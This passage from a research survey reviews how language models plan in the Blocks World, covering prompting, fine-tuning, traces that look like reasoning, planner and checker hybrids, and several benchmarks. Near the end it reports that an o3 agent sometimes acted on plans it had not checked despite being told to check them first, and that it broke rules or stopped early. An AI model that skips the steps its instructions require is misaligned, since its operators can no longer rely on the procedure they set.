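Scores on larger or renamed problems show how often a model finds a plan, but not how it finds one. To study that, researchers have changed a model's prompt or training, or checked the reasoning it writes before its answer.

### Teaching a method in the prompt

Language models often do better when the examples in a prompt include intermediate reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. One explanation is that the model learns the method from the examples. If so, it should be able to apply the method to larger problems of the same kind. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this on Blocks World problems.

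They wrote five prompts, from the most general to the narrowest:

- **Step by step:** adds only "let's think step by step", which suits any problem.
- **Progression proof:** gives the state before and after each action and the reason the action is legal, which suits any PDDL problem.
- **Universal algorithm:** demonstrates the table-first method, which solves every Blocks World problem.
- **Stacking:** shows how to build one tower when all the blocks start on the table.
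- **Alphabetical stacking:** does the same, but the tower is always in alphabetical order.

The main comparison used 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. The examples in the stacking prompt had two or three blocks.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
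|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Step by step | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking examples without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking examples with reasoning | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt came close to GPT-4's improvement to 59.3%, but their results are less clear-cut. The universal algorithm, a method for all blocks problems, raised GPT-4 to 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the stacking prompt. The general method therefore helped a lot on this easy task, though it didn't meaningfully improve results on problems that required taking towers apart first.

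Accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. The models may never have learned the method, or they may have learned it but made more mistakes in longer plans. A tower of 20 blocks takes 38 actions, so even rare mistakes would make many plans fail.

Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to separate the two explanations. They gave five models all 118 sums with single-digit numbers and single-digit results, and every model got all of them right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of such sums, so the researchers concluded that accumulated error was not the cause. But in a long expression the model must also find the right sum to do next, and mistakes in that step could accumulate.

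Reasoning models have since removed much of the need for hand-written examples. In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's standard problems without an example, and later models have written valid plans with hundreds of actions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 96% of the 300 four-block problems used by Kharlapenko and colleagues. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size from the same company, solved 38% when it wrote out its reasoning.

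Ordinary models have improved too. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the same problems and wrote about 560 tokens per problem, compared with QwQ-32B's 3,600. But with the Mystery Blocksworld names, GPT-4.1 solved just 18%, about half of QwQ-32B's score.

### Training on correct plans

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 blocks problems with their plans, setting aside a fifth of them to monitor the training. The model then solved 122 of the 600 standard problems. The researchers considered this a poor result, but before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had solved only 6 when given an example in the prompt.

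A larger experiment had much better results. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Bohnet, Nova and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, a small Google model, on plans from Fast Downward. They used 25,500 training examples for problems with 3 to 7 blocks. Without fine-tuning, the model solved 12% of such problems even with 70 examples in its prompt.

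| Blocks in the training problems | Solved with 3–7 blocks | Solved with 8–20 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | 96.3% | 34.2% |
| 8–20 | 98.3% | 67.0% |

The same study instead put many solved problems in the prompt, each with a plan but no reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35% with one example to 48% with 40, and more examples didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and reached 43% with 200 examples. Easy examples could be more useful than hard ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36% of problems with 8 or 9 blocks when given 70 examples with 3 to 7 blocks, but only 18% when the 70 examples also had 8 or 9 blocks.

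The DeepMind researchers present their results as evidence against *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Both found that performance fell on problems larger than the examples. The DeepMind model, fine-tuned on problems with at most seven blocks, solved a third of those with 8 to 20, so it did carry over some of what it had learned. That result concerns training, whereas Stechly and colleagues tested prompts.

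Bohnet and colleagues also noticed that the fine-tuned model never made illegal stack and unstack actions at the same step number. They attributed this to a correlation in the training data between the step and the type of action, but the rules of the Blocks World explain it more simply. The hand starts empty and every legal plan alternates between lifting a block and setting one down, so unstack can occur only at odd steps and stack only at even ones.

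### Training on mistakes and corrections

A classical planner's plans contain no mistakes, so a model trained only on them has no examples of recovering from one. *Search, Fail, Recover* tries to teach recovery to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At each step the model can add an action, mark the plan as finished or go back to an earlier step.

Training begins with correct plans. The model then continues partial solutions, and a program checks its actions. When an attempt fails, the program adds a training example in which the correct response is to return to the step before the mistake. The starting point gradually moves from the end of the solution to the beginning, so the model has to complete more of the plan.

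The researchers had 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks. They used 3,035 for training, none of which needed more than 16 actions, and 2,740 for testing, many of which needed longer plans.

| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct plans only | 29.4% |
| Correct plans, mistakes and corrections | 50.4% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement over correct plans of 13 percentage points, but these figures give 21. The untrained model may have scored zero partly because the answer format was unfamiliar.

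Learning to go back to an earlier step explains only a small part of the gain. The model trained on mistakes was the only one to solve about 690 of the test problems. It went back in just over 11% of these, which is fewer than 80 problems, or about 3% of the test set. Most of the improvement probably came from the additional and more varied training examples.

The Blocks World is also a poor test of the value of backtracking, because a later action can always undo a mistake. In another of the paper's tasks, a model had to find its way through a hidden network with dead ends, and training on mistakes raised the success rate from 3.8% to 76.5%.

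A simpler approach is to train a model to detect an illegal move and start again. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) trained the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B on problems with 8 or 9 blocks. Some training examples contained the beginning of a correct plan, one illegal move and a marker meaning "abort". Whenever the model wrote this marker during testing, a program discarded the attempt and let the model try again.

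The share of valid plans rose from 70.4% to 93.3%, with an average of 1.1 attempts per problem. But the improvement over a model given the same amount of training without the abort examples was just 6.8 points. As in *Search, Fail, Recover*, much of the apparent benefit of learning from mistakes may come from more training.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer. In the Blocks World, a trace could list the state after every action, and a program could check each state using the add and delete lists. This would let researchers score the trace separately from the plan.

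Reasoning models write much less orderly traces. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that DeepSeek R1 wrote for a blocks problem with the Mystery names. The plan has four actions, but R1 fills many columns of text with guesses, corrections and repeated checks. A program can check the actions R1 proposes, but it is unclear which of the surrounding sentences count as steps in an argument.

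Kambhampati's group therefore trained its own small models to write traces in a fixed format, using mazes instead of blocks. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used a 30 × 30 grid and took its training traces from A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising square. Each trace recorded the squares the algorithm considered and their estimated distances to the goal. A checker could run a model's trace and report any step that A* would not allow, such as exploring a wall.

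On mazes like those it was trained on, one model found a correct path 80% of the time, and 98% of the traces before those paths were valid. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. It solved 16% of the longest ones, and nearly half of its correct paths followed an invalid trace.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, found the same pattern in school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). A program generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others, so it could check whether each step of a trace used the right quantities. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic and followed the required format but used the wrong quantities.

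In both studies, a correct answer was a good sign of a valid trace on familiar problems but a much weaker one on harder problems. Reinforcement learning did not reliably strengthen this link. In one of the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded a model for correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not favor valid traces over invalid ones.

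### Training on the wrong traces

Changing the traces during training tests more directly whether their content matters. The maze researchers gave each training problem the A* trace of a different maze but kept the correct path as the answer. A model trained on these swapped traces solved 83% of familiar mazes, compared with 80% for the model trained on correct traces and 10% for one trained on paths alone. On another type of maze, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89%, compared with 56% for the model trained on correct traces.

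A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace lets it do more computation before it answers, whatever the trace contains. This may be why irrelevant traces helped. The researchers emphasize consistency, because accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, but lower when the training set mixed the two.

The mathematics study repeated the swap and also scrambled the words in some sentences of the training traces:

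| Traces used in training | Correct answers, familiar problems | Correct answers, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

A program that always answered zero would have scored about 15%, so the model trained on swapped traces had learned almost nothing that helped with the hardest problems. Its 81.7% came mostly from short problems. The content of the traces mattered in mathematics, at least for hard problems, though a little scrambling did no harm. The opposite result in mazes may depend on the task, so we can't predict from either study what swapped traces would do in the Blocks World.

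Kambhampati and colleagues argue from such results that people should stop calling these traces "reasoning" or "thinking". They speculate that a trace may work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

### Evidence that traces do real work

Other researchers accept that the ordinary English meaning of a trace can mislead readers about what its tokens do, but argue that the tokens are still part of the computation and can be essential to it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a trace as a store of intermediate results. The model generates each token in a separate round of computation, and the text written so far carries information from one round to the next.

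The best evidence from blocks comes from QwQ-32B, whose internal representations of the renamed actions came to reflect what the actions did. This change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's traces to the ordinary model it was built from, that model's representations changed in a similar way. The text of the traces must therefore contain information that even a model not trained as a reasoning model can use.

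Mixing these representations into the early part of the model's reasoning raised accuracy slightly, but in the model's early layers random numbers also helped, perhaps by weakening the misleading associations of words like "attack". From about the twentieth layer on, the real representations helped more than random ones. In a separate test, removing the real representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than removing mismatched ones. These effects are small, but they are evidence that the representations affect accuracy, because the researchers changed them and observed the result.

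A model can also track the state of a problem without writing it down. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on plans for two planning domains, then trained simple classifiers to read its internal activity partway through a plan. The classifiers could detect whether a possible next action was legal and whether some facts were true, even when the model had been fine-tuned on plans that listed only actions. In a blocks problem, one such fact would be that B is clear.

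Training on random legal actions generally produced more accurate internal representations than training on plans generated by a planner, probably because random actions lead to a wider range of states. Internal tracking of states could explain how a model can give a correct answer after an invalid trace. But a classifier only shows that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

### From small models to the largest ones

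Training two models that differ only in their traces is a strong test of whether correct traces improve accuracy. If the model with swapped traces does as well, correct traces were not necessary for that level of accuracy. But a model trained on correct traces may still rely on the traces it writes. To test that, researchers could alter a trace while the model is writing it. In a blocks problem, they could insert the false statement that C is still on A and see whether the model then outputs a move to lift C again.

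The models in these experiments were also much smaller than DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The maze models had about 380 million and the mathematics models 124 million. Each learned a single task and one trace format. The largest models are trained on a wide range of text and then on many kinds of problem, so they may depend on their traces differently. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on mazes, but that model is still far smaller than R1.

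Researchers outside the companies that make the largest models can't easily repeat these experiments on them. Retraining one is very expensive, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the full traces of their leading models, so Bohnet and colleagues had only summaries of Gemini's.

The length of a trace is not a reliable substitute for its content. In *Beyond Semantics*, the rank correlation between trace length and the amount of searching A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on a different type of maze.

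## Language models working with planners, plan checkers and simulators

In the tests so far, a language model had to find the plan by itself. Developers can also connect it to a program that searches for plans, checks them or simulates the blocks. The score then describes the whole system, and much of it may be due to the other program. The four main designs offer different guarantees:

| Design | What the model writes | What the other program does | Guarantee |
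|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A problem file in PDDL | A classical planner searches for a plan | The plan is valid for the problem in the file |
| Checking loop | A plan | A plan validator accepts it or sends back errors | Any accepted plan is valid under the validator's rules |
| Programming | A search heuristic or a general method | A planner uses the heuristic, or a computer runs the method | Plans found with a heuristic are valid, but a general method can be wrong |
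| Acting | One action at a time | A simulator carries out each legal action | Every action taken was legal, but the result may miss the goal |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give a five-block problem that can illustrate all four. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5. It leaves open what b2 and b5 stand on, so this is only one way to satisfy it:

```
Start      Goal

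 b5
 b3
 b4         b4
 b2         b1   b3
 b1         b2   b5
```

GPT-4, working alone, produced a six-move plan. The first three moves put b5 on the table, b3 on b5, and b4 on the table. The fourth puts b2 on b5, which is illegal because b3 is already there. The last two put b1 on b2 and b4 on b1. If the fourth move had put b2 on the table or on b3, the plan would have been valid and optimal. Six moves is the minimum because all five blocks have to move and b4 has to move twice, since it starts above b1 and must end up above it again.

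### Translating the problem for a planner

LLM+P uses GPT-4 only to translate the English description into a PDDL problem file and the finished plan back into English. The planner Fast Downward finds the plan. A person has to supply the domain file and one example of a description with its problem file.

Without the example in the prompt, GPT-4 described the hand with an atom, "empty", that the domain file doesn't define, and left out the fact that b1 is on the table. Either mistake is enough to prevent a solution. The second does so because the rules let the hand pick up b1 only from the table or another block. With the example, GPT-4 wrote a correct file, and the planner returned a 12-action plan that puts b2 on the table.

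Liu and colleagues tested LLM+P on 20 blocks problems. It found an optimal plan for 18 of them, but for none when they removed the example from the prompt. GPT-4 alone found optimal plans for at most four. In Floortile, a domain in which robots paint patterns on a floor, LLM+P solved none of the problems. One of GPT-4's mistakes there was to leave out which tiles were connected.

These results measure how well GPT-4 translates, since Fast Downward does all the planning. The blocks problems are also unusually easy to translate, because a sentence such as "b5 is on top of b3" corresponds to one atom, on(b5,b3).

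### A group of agents that repairs the PDDL

The system that La Malfa and colleagues built goes further, because the model writes the domain file as well. Several "agents", which are calls to the same language model with different instructions, work on the files:

1. A coordinating agent turns the English task into a structured summary and then into PDDL.
2. A planner such as Fast Downward tries to solve the problem.
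3. The coordinator reads the error messages from the planner and validator and chooses an agent to repair the files. One agent fixes syntax, for example, and another adapts the files to the planner. The coordinator can also write instructions for a new agent.
4. After at most four rounds, another agent translates the plan into English.

The revised paper compares this system with the same models working alone on four PlanBench tasks:

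| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

With the planner, GPT-5.4 gained between 51 and 93 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it was already close to 100%. GPT-5.4 could evidently describe these problems in PDDL much better than it could solve them. Errors by the language model that graded the answers can't explain gains this large.

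La Malfa and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-5-mini on ordinary blocks problems. The system did not change the model's success rate when the solution had at most 8 actions, but raised it by 7 percentage points when the solution had 10 to 12.

Translating problems into PDDL can also lower a model's success rate. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% of puzzles directly but 68% with the system's translation into PDDL. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%.

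### When the translated goal is wrong

A planner solves the problem in the file, which may not be the problem the user had in mind. Suppose the model reverses one goal of the five-block problem and writes on(b5,b3) instead of on(b3,b5). The file is still correct PDDL and the problem still has a solution, so the planner returns a plan that leaves b5 on b3. VAL accepts this plan because it checks the plan against the same file.

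Some mistakes make the problem unsolvable, which alerts the user that something is wrong. If the model reverses on(b1,b2) instead, the goal requires both b2 and b4 to be directly on b1, so the planner finds no plan. Mistakes that produce a different but solvable problem are more dangerous because the planner returns a plan and the user gets no such warning.

One agent in La Malfa and colleagues' system compares the PDDL with the constraints in the original English. This could catch a reversed goal, but the agent is also a language model and can misread the sentence in the same way. La Malfa and colleagues also mention Planetarium, a dataset of about 145,000 descriptions with matching PDDL. It comes with a program that checks whether two PDDL files describe the same problem, which is useful for testing translators, but a user with a new problem has no correct file to compare against.

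A person can read the goal before the planner runs. This is easy for three goals about blocks but much harder for a long file about deliveries or work schedules.

### Sending errors back to the model

The checking loop leaves the planning to the model. In the five-block problem, VAL would reject the eighth action of GPT-4's plan, stack(b2,b5), and report that b5 is not clear. A program would put this message into a new prompt, and GPT-4 would try again. The loop ends when VAL accepts a plan or the model runs out of rounds.

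Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) named this design LLM-Modulo in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They object that using the model only for translation wastes its broad knowledge and limits the system to problems that a planner can express and solve. A checking loop can combine several checkers, such as one for a travel budget and another for opening hours, even if no planner can handle the whole problem.

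In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from the plan checker VAL on 50 Blocks World problems that it had already failed. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of them (82%). If these 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of the standard set, compared with 34% alone.

The group later tried the loop with reasoning models on the 110 larger blocks problems:

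| Model and problems | Solved alone | Solved with feedback | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard problems it had failed | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 | up to 15 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld problems it had failed | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 | up to 15 |
| o1-preview, larger problems | 26 of 110 | 108 of 110 | 7 |
| o1-mini, larger problems | 1 of 110 | 11 of 110 | 4 |

A loop gives the model both more attempts and information about its mistakes, and neither study separates the two effects. At o1-preview's success rate of 24% per attempt, eight independent attempts would solve at most roughly 88% of the problems. The model solved 98% in the loop, so the error messages probably helped too.

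The results for o1-mini and Mystery Blocksworld show the design's main weakness, which is that VAL can reject bad plans but the model still has to come up with a good one. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the system is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, because the checker is sound. Whether it is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, depends on the model.

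The loop also can't prove that a problem is unsolvable, because it just stops when it runs out of rounds. A classical planner can prove this for a small problem by searching every reachable state and finding that none satisfies the goal.

If a language model replaces VAL, the plans it accepts are no longer guaranteed to be correct. Kambhampati and colleagues describe graph-colouring experiments in which GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers, because it rejected some correct ones and went on to give wrong ones.

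Extra rounds raise the cost. On the larger blocks problems, Valmeekam and colleagues paid $52 for o1-preview alone and $139 with the loop. But a cheaper model in a loop can sometimes replace a more expensive one. On a calendar scheduling task, GPT-4o-mini with a checker reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

A planner can repair a language model's faulty plan instead of returning it to the model. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocks World plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and removes its flaws. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. The repaired plans were longer, at 10.8 actions instead of 8.5. With the Mystery names, LPG needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's drafts, fewer than from a random plan (20.5) but slightly more than from an empty one (15.8).

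### Programs that a model writes once

All of these systems call the model again for every new problem. A model can instead write a program for the whole domain, which then runs on any number of problems without further calls to the model.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write search heuristics in Python. Each model received the domain file, two sample problems and example heuristics for two other domains. For each domain, the model wrote 25 heuristics, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training problems. The largest blocks problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

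DeepSeek R1's best heuristic for blocks adds 1 for each misplaced block that the goal mentions, plus 2 for every block above it. In the five-block problem, b1 has four blocks above it and contributes 9, b4 contributes 5, and b3 contributes 3. If only these three count as misplaced, the estimate is 17, although the shortest plan has 12 actions. The estimate is too high partly because b5 sits above all three blocks and is counted three times.

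An inaccurate estimate can still lead the search to choose the right action. In the Sussman anomaly, the heuristic that ignores delete lists prefers picking up B, which leads to stacking B on C too early. R1's heuristic gives an estimate of 4 after that action and 2 after unstack(C,A), so the search starts correctly.

The researchers used the heuristics in Pyperplan, a slow teaching planner written in Python, and compared the results with those of Fast Downward, which is written in the much faster language C++. The test had 90 blocks problems:

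| Heuristic | Planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 6 |
| FF, a standard heuristic that ignores delete lists | Pyperplan | 24 |
| FF | Fast Downward | 27 |
| Best standard heuristic for blocks | Fast Downward | 44 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pyperplan | 37 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 66 |
| Learned from the training problems by a statistical method | Fast Downward | 72 |

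R1's heuristic solved 73% of these problems. When R1 wrote the plans itself, it solved 42% of a different set of problems from the same competition domain. The comparison is inexact, but it suggests that R1 was better at writing a useful heuristic than at writing a plan of hundreds of actions without a mistake. Generating its 200 heuristics for eight domains cost about $6 in total.

Every plan found this way is valid, even if the heuristic is bad, because the planner still applies the rules itself. But a bad heuristic can waste the available time, or make the planner discard a solvable state by assigning it an infinite estimate.

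A general policy replaces the search. In the Blocks World, it could be a short program that follows the table-first method, which would solve the five-block problem in 14 actions, two more than necessary. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), the model first summarizes the domain and states a strategy, then writes it as a Python program. An automatic procedure runs the program on training problems and prompts the model for corrections. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) has a model write either a policy or a function that rates states, with only one other domain as an example.

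A policy that solves the training problems might still fail on others, for instance when two blocks in the same tower belong to different goal towers and no training problem had that arrangement. A validator can catch the faulty plan, but the system then has no search to fall back on. Corrêa and colleagues add that some domains, such as Sokoban, have no simple strategy to write down, though a heuristic can still help there.

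### Acting in a simulator, one action at a time

An agent in a simulator can look at the blocks, take an action and see the result before choosing the next. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tests agents this way. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface through which language models find and use external tools, so researchers can connect different agents to the simulator without rewriting it.

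Jobs and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ten scenarios in each of five categories, with 3 to 20 blocks and one attempt per scenario. The table was also limited to between three and six towers. The agent has seven tools. One gives the rules, one shows the current state, one checks a proposed plan, and the other four carry out the standard blocks actions.

| Category | What distinguishes it | Solved | Average time | Average cost |
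|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every block can move straight to its final place | 8 of 10 | 76 seconds | $0.08 |
| Detours | Some blocks have to be set aside first | 7 of 10 | 290 seconds | $0.30 |
| Impossible | No plan exists under the rules | 10 of 10 | 125 seconds | $0.08 |
| Block sizes | No block may go on a smaller one | 7 of 10 | 732 seconds | $0.50 |
| Hidden blocks | The agent can identify only the top two blocks of each tower | 6 of 10 | 676 seconds | $0.63 |

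The five-block problem belongs in the second category, because b4 has to be set aside. If the table had room for only three towers, the planner's 12-action plan would fail at the step that puts b2 on the table, but the agent could put b2 on b3 instead. If the lower blocks were hidden, the agent would see only b5 and b3 at first and would not find b1 until it had moved three blocks. In that case, no one could write the complete initial state for a classical planner.

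With ten scenarios per category, the difference between 80% and 60% is two scenarios and could easily be due to chance. The increases in time and cost are clearer evidence that the later categories are harder. o3's perfect score on impossible problems is a large improvement on the 27% that Valmeekam and colleagues measured for o1-preview, although the problems differ and o3 had tools. In the category with block sizes, however, o3 called some solvable problems impossible.

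The o3 agent failed 12 of the 40 solvable scenarios even though it could check its plans. Its instructions tell it to check a plan before acting, but, unlike in a checking loop, no program stops it from acting on an unchecked plan. The checking tool also tests only whether the actions are legal, not whether they reach the goal. Jobs and colleagues report that the agent sometimes violated a rule while acting or stopped too early.

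### What physical simulation adds

That simulator still treats stack(b1,b2) as a single step that always works if it is legal. A real hand has to reach b1, grip it without knocking over a neighbouring tower and let go of it in the right position.

*ToyBlocks*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, simulates a robot arm and wooden blocks with realistic physics. The arm can push and flip blocks as well as stack them. Some blocks have letters or pictures on their faces, so the robot may have to turn one over to find out where it belongs. Block sizes and table height vary between scenes to test whether a robot can handle dimensions it has not encountered before.

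In ToyBlocks, one kind of model chooses the next action, much as a STRIPS planner does, and another controls the arm. To produce training examples, the system first uses trial and error to learn short skills, such as pushing or flipping a block. A planner that considers both the order of the actions and the arm's movements then combines these skills into longer tasks. During this training, the simulator can supply the exact position of every block, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images.

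Researchers can therefore change one part at a time. For instance, they could add more examples of flipping and see whether the robot improves on tasks it didn't practise. A plan in a symbolic test fails only if it contains a wrong action or misses the goal, but in ToyBlocks the robot can also choose the right action and still drop the block. A plan validator couldn't predict the drop from atoms such as on(b1,b2).

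*BuilderBench* (2025) also uses a simulated robot and physical blocks, with more than 42 structures to build. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Flash put some of the blocks in place but failed the hard tasks. They usually didn't discover the skills those structures require, which an agent has to find by experimenting in the simulator.

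## Why the Blocks World stays in use and how far its results carry over

Few people need a program that restacks labelled blocks, so a Blocks World score is mainly interesting for what it suggests about other tasks. Researchers usually justify using the domain by saying that it makes clean tests easy to run, but this doesn't show that the results carry over. Only a few studies provide evidence on whether they do.

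### Why researchers still choose it

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues give several reasons for testing language models on formal planning problems. A program can check every plan, so no person or second model has to grade the answers. Researchers can also generate new problems and control their difficulty.

The rules of the Blocks World also fit in a prompt. PlanBench explains them in about a dozen English sentences. After decades of study, researchers know how long typical plans are and know of a simple method that solves every problem, so they have a baseline for new scores.

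Other puzzles share most of these advantages. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses a sliding-tile puzzle because it is well studied, has unambiguous rules and makes solutions easy to verify. The main difference may be that so many earlier papers used the Blocks World.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) calls domains like the Blocks World "a common benchmark choice". *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) notes that PlanBench and another test set, TRAC, consist mostly of the Blocks World and its variants. Neither paper counts how many language-model studies use the Blocks World.

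### What the blocks leave out

The Blocks World is convenient partly because it leaves out much of what makes everyday planning hard. Suppose a driver has to deliver a wedding cake. Traffic is unpredictable, and the driver may not know whether anyone is there to open the door. The cake has to arrive on time, the van has limited fuel, and the fastest road has a toll. Other drivers want the same parking space. If the driver drops the cake, no later action can repair it.

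The standard Blocks World includes none of this. Some variants, such as the simulator with hidden blocks, add a missing element, but most published scores come from the plain version. Corrêa and colleagues likewise leave planning with time and numbers to future work.

For interpreting a score, it matters most that every mistake in the Blocks World is reversible. Each legal action has another that undoes it, so a bad choice adds at most two actions to the shortest plan. A program that chose legal actions at random would eventually solve every solvable problem, because it could never get stuck.

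In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, some mistakes cannot be undone. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. A solver has to foresee this before making the push, while a Blocks World solver never needs that kind of foresight.

A model that writes its whole plan at once has no chance to correct an illegal action, and VAL rejects any plan that contains one. A Blocks World test that accepts any valid plan therefore measures how accurately a model follows rules much more than how well it avoids dead ends.

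### Questions about single steps

*ACPBench Hard*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, breaks planning down into questions that a classical planner has to resolve as it runs. Kokel and colleagues at IBM wrote 1,040 questions, ten of each of eight types for each of 13 domains. The domains come from *ACPBench* (2025), which used 12 standard test domains and one new one. That earlier test had yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but in the harder version the model has to write out the answer.

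The examples below use the three-block problem, with C on A and B beside them. The scores cover all 13 domains.

| Question | Example of a correct answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Best of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | unstack(C,A) and pick-up(B) | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| What would unstack(C,A) change? | holding(C) and clear(A) become true; on(C,A), clear(C) and handempty become false | 78% | 89% | 89% |
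| Which atom can never become true? | on(A,A) | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Which action can never become possible? | stack(A,A) | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Where is the first illegal action in a sequence? | Step 2, if the sequence begins unstack(C,A), pick-up(B) | 62% | 26% | 78% |
| Which one or two actions in a row can a plan do without? | pick-up(B), put-down(B) at the start | 54% | 46% | 65% |
| Which atom must become true in every plan? | clear(A) | 29% | 56% | 56% |
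| Which action brings the goal one step closer? | unstack(C,A) | 55% | 80% | 80% |

A model writing a plan needs to find only one good action at a time. Kokel and colleagues ask for a complete list of possible actions, so they go too far in concluding that models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible. OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 97.8% of PlanBench's standard blocks problems, yet on this question it scored only 44% when the list had to be complete and 57% with partial credit.

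Strict scoring also does not show how close o1-preview came to finding the illegal actions. Of its wrong answers, 86% were off by a single step, so about 90% of all its answers were either correct or one step away.

The results for DeepSeek R1 are harder to trust because Kokel and colleagues capped its answers at 1,000 tokens. In Obadinma and Zhu's experiments, R1 wrote about 14,000 tokens for an ordinary blocks problem, so the cap probably cut off many answers before R1 had finished reasoning. Under the cap, R1 named all the possible actions in 5% of cases and did worse than DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model from the same company, on six of the eight question types.

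The effect of the prompt format did not carry over from PlanBench either. GPT-4 did much worse on PlanBench when given the problems in PDDL. On *ACPBench Hard*, switching from English to PDDL raised DeepSeek V3's average from 39% to 44%, and using both raised it to 47%.

None of the 15 models is newer than 2025, so the scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 would answer.

### Pushing a box along a corridor

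SokoBench reduces Sokoban to a single corridor. The player (@) starts at one end, the goal (.) is at the other, and one box ($) stands between them:

```
############
#@   $    .#
############
```

The solution here is to move right eight times. A model only has to work out how many moves it needs and write that many. Monti and colleagues used corridors with 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations, and tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

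Monti and colleagues suggest a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" in their abstract, but they attribute the failures mostly to miscounting. If a model had a 3% chance of losing count at each square, it would solve about 47% of corridors with 25 squares and 5% of those with 100.

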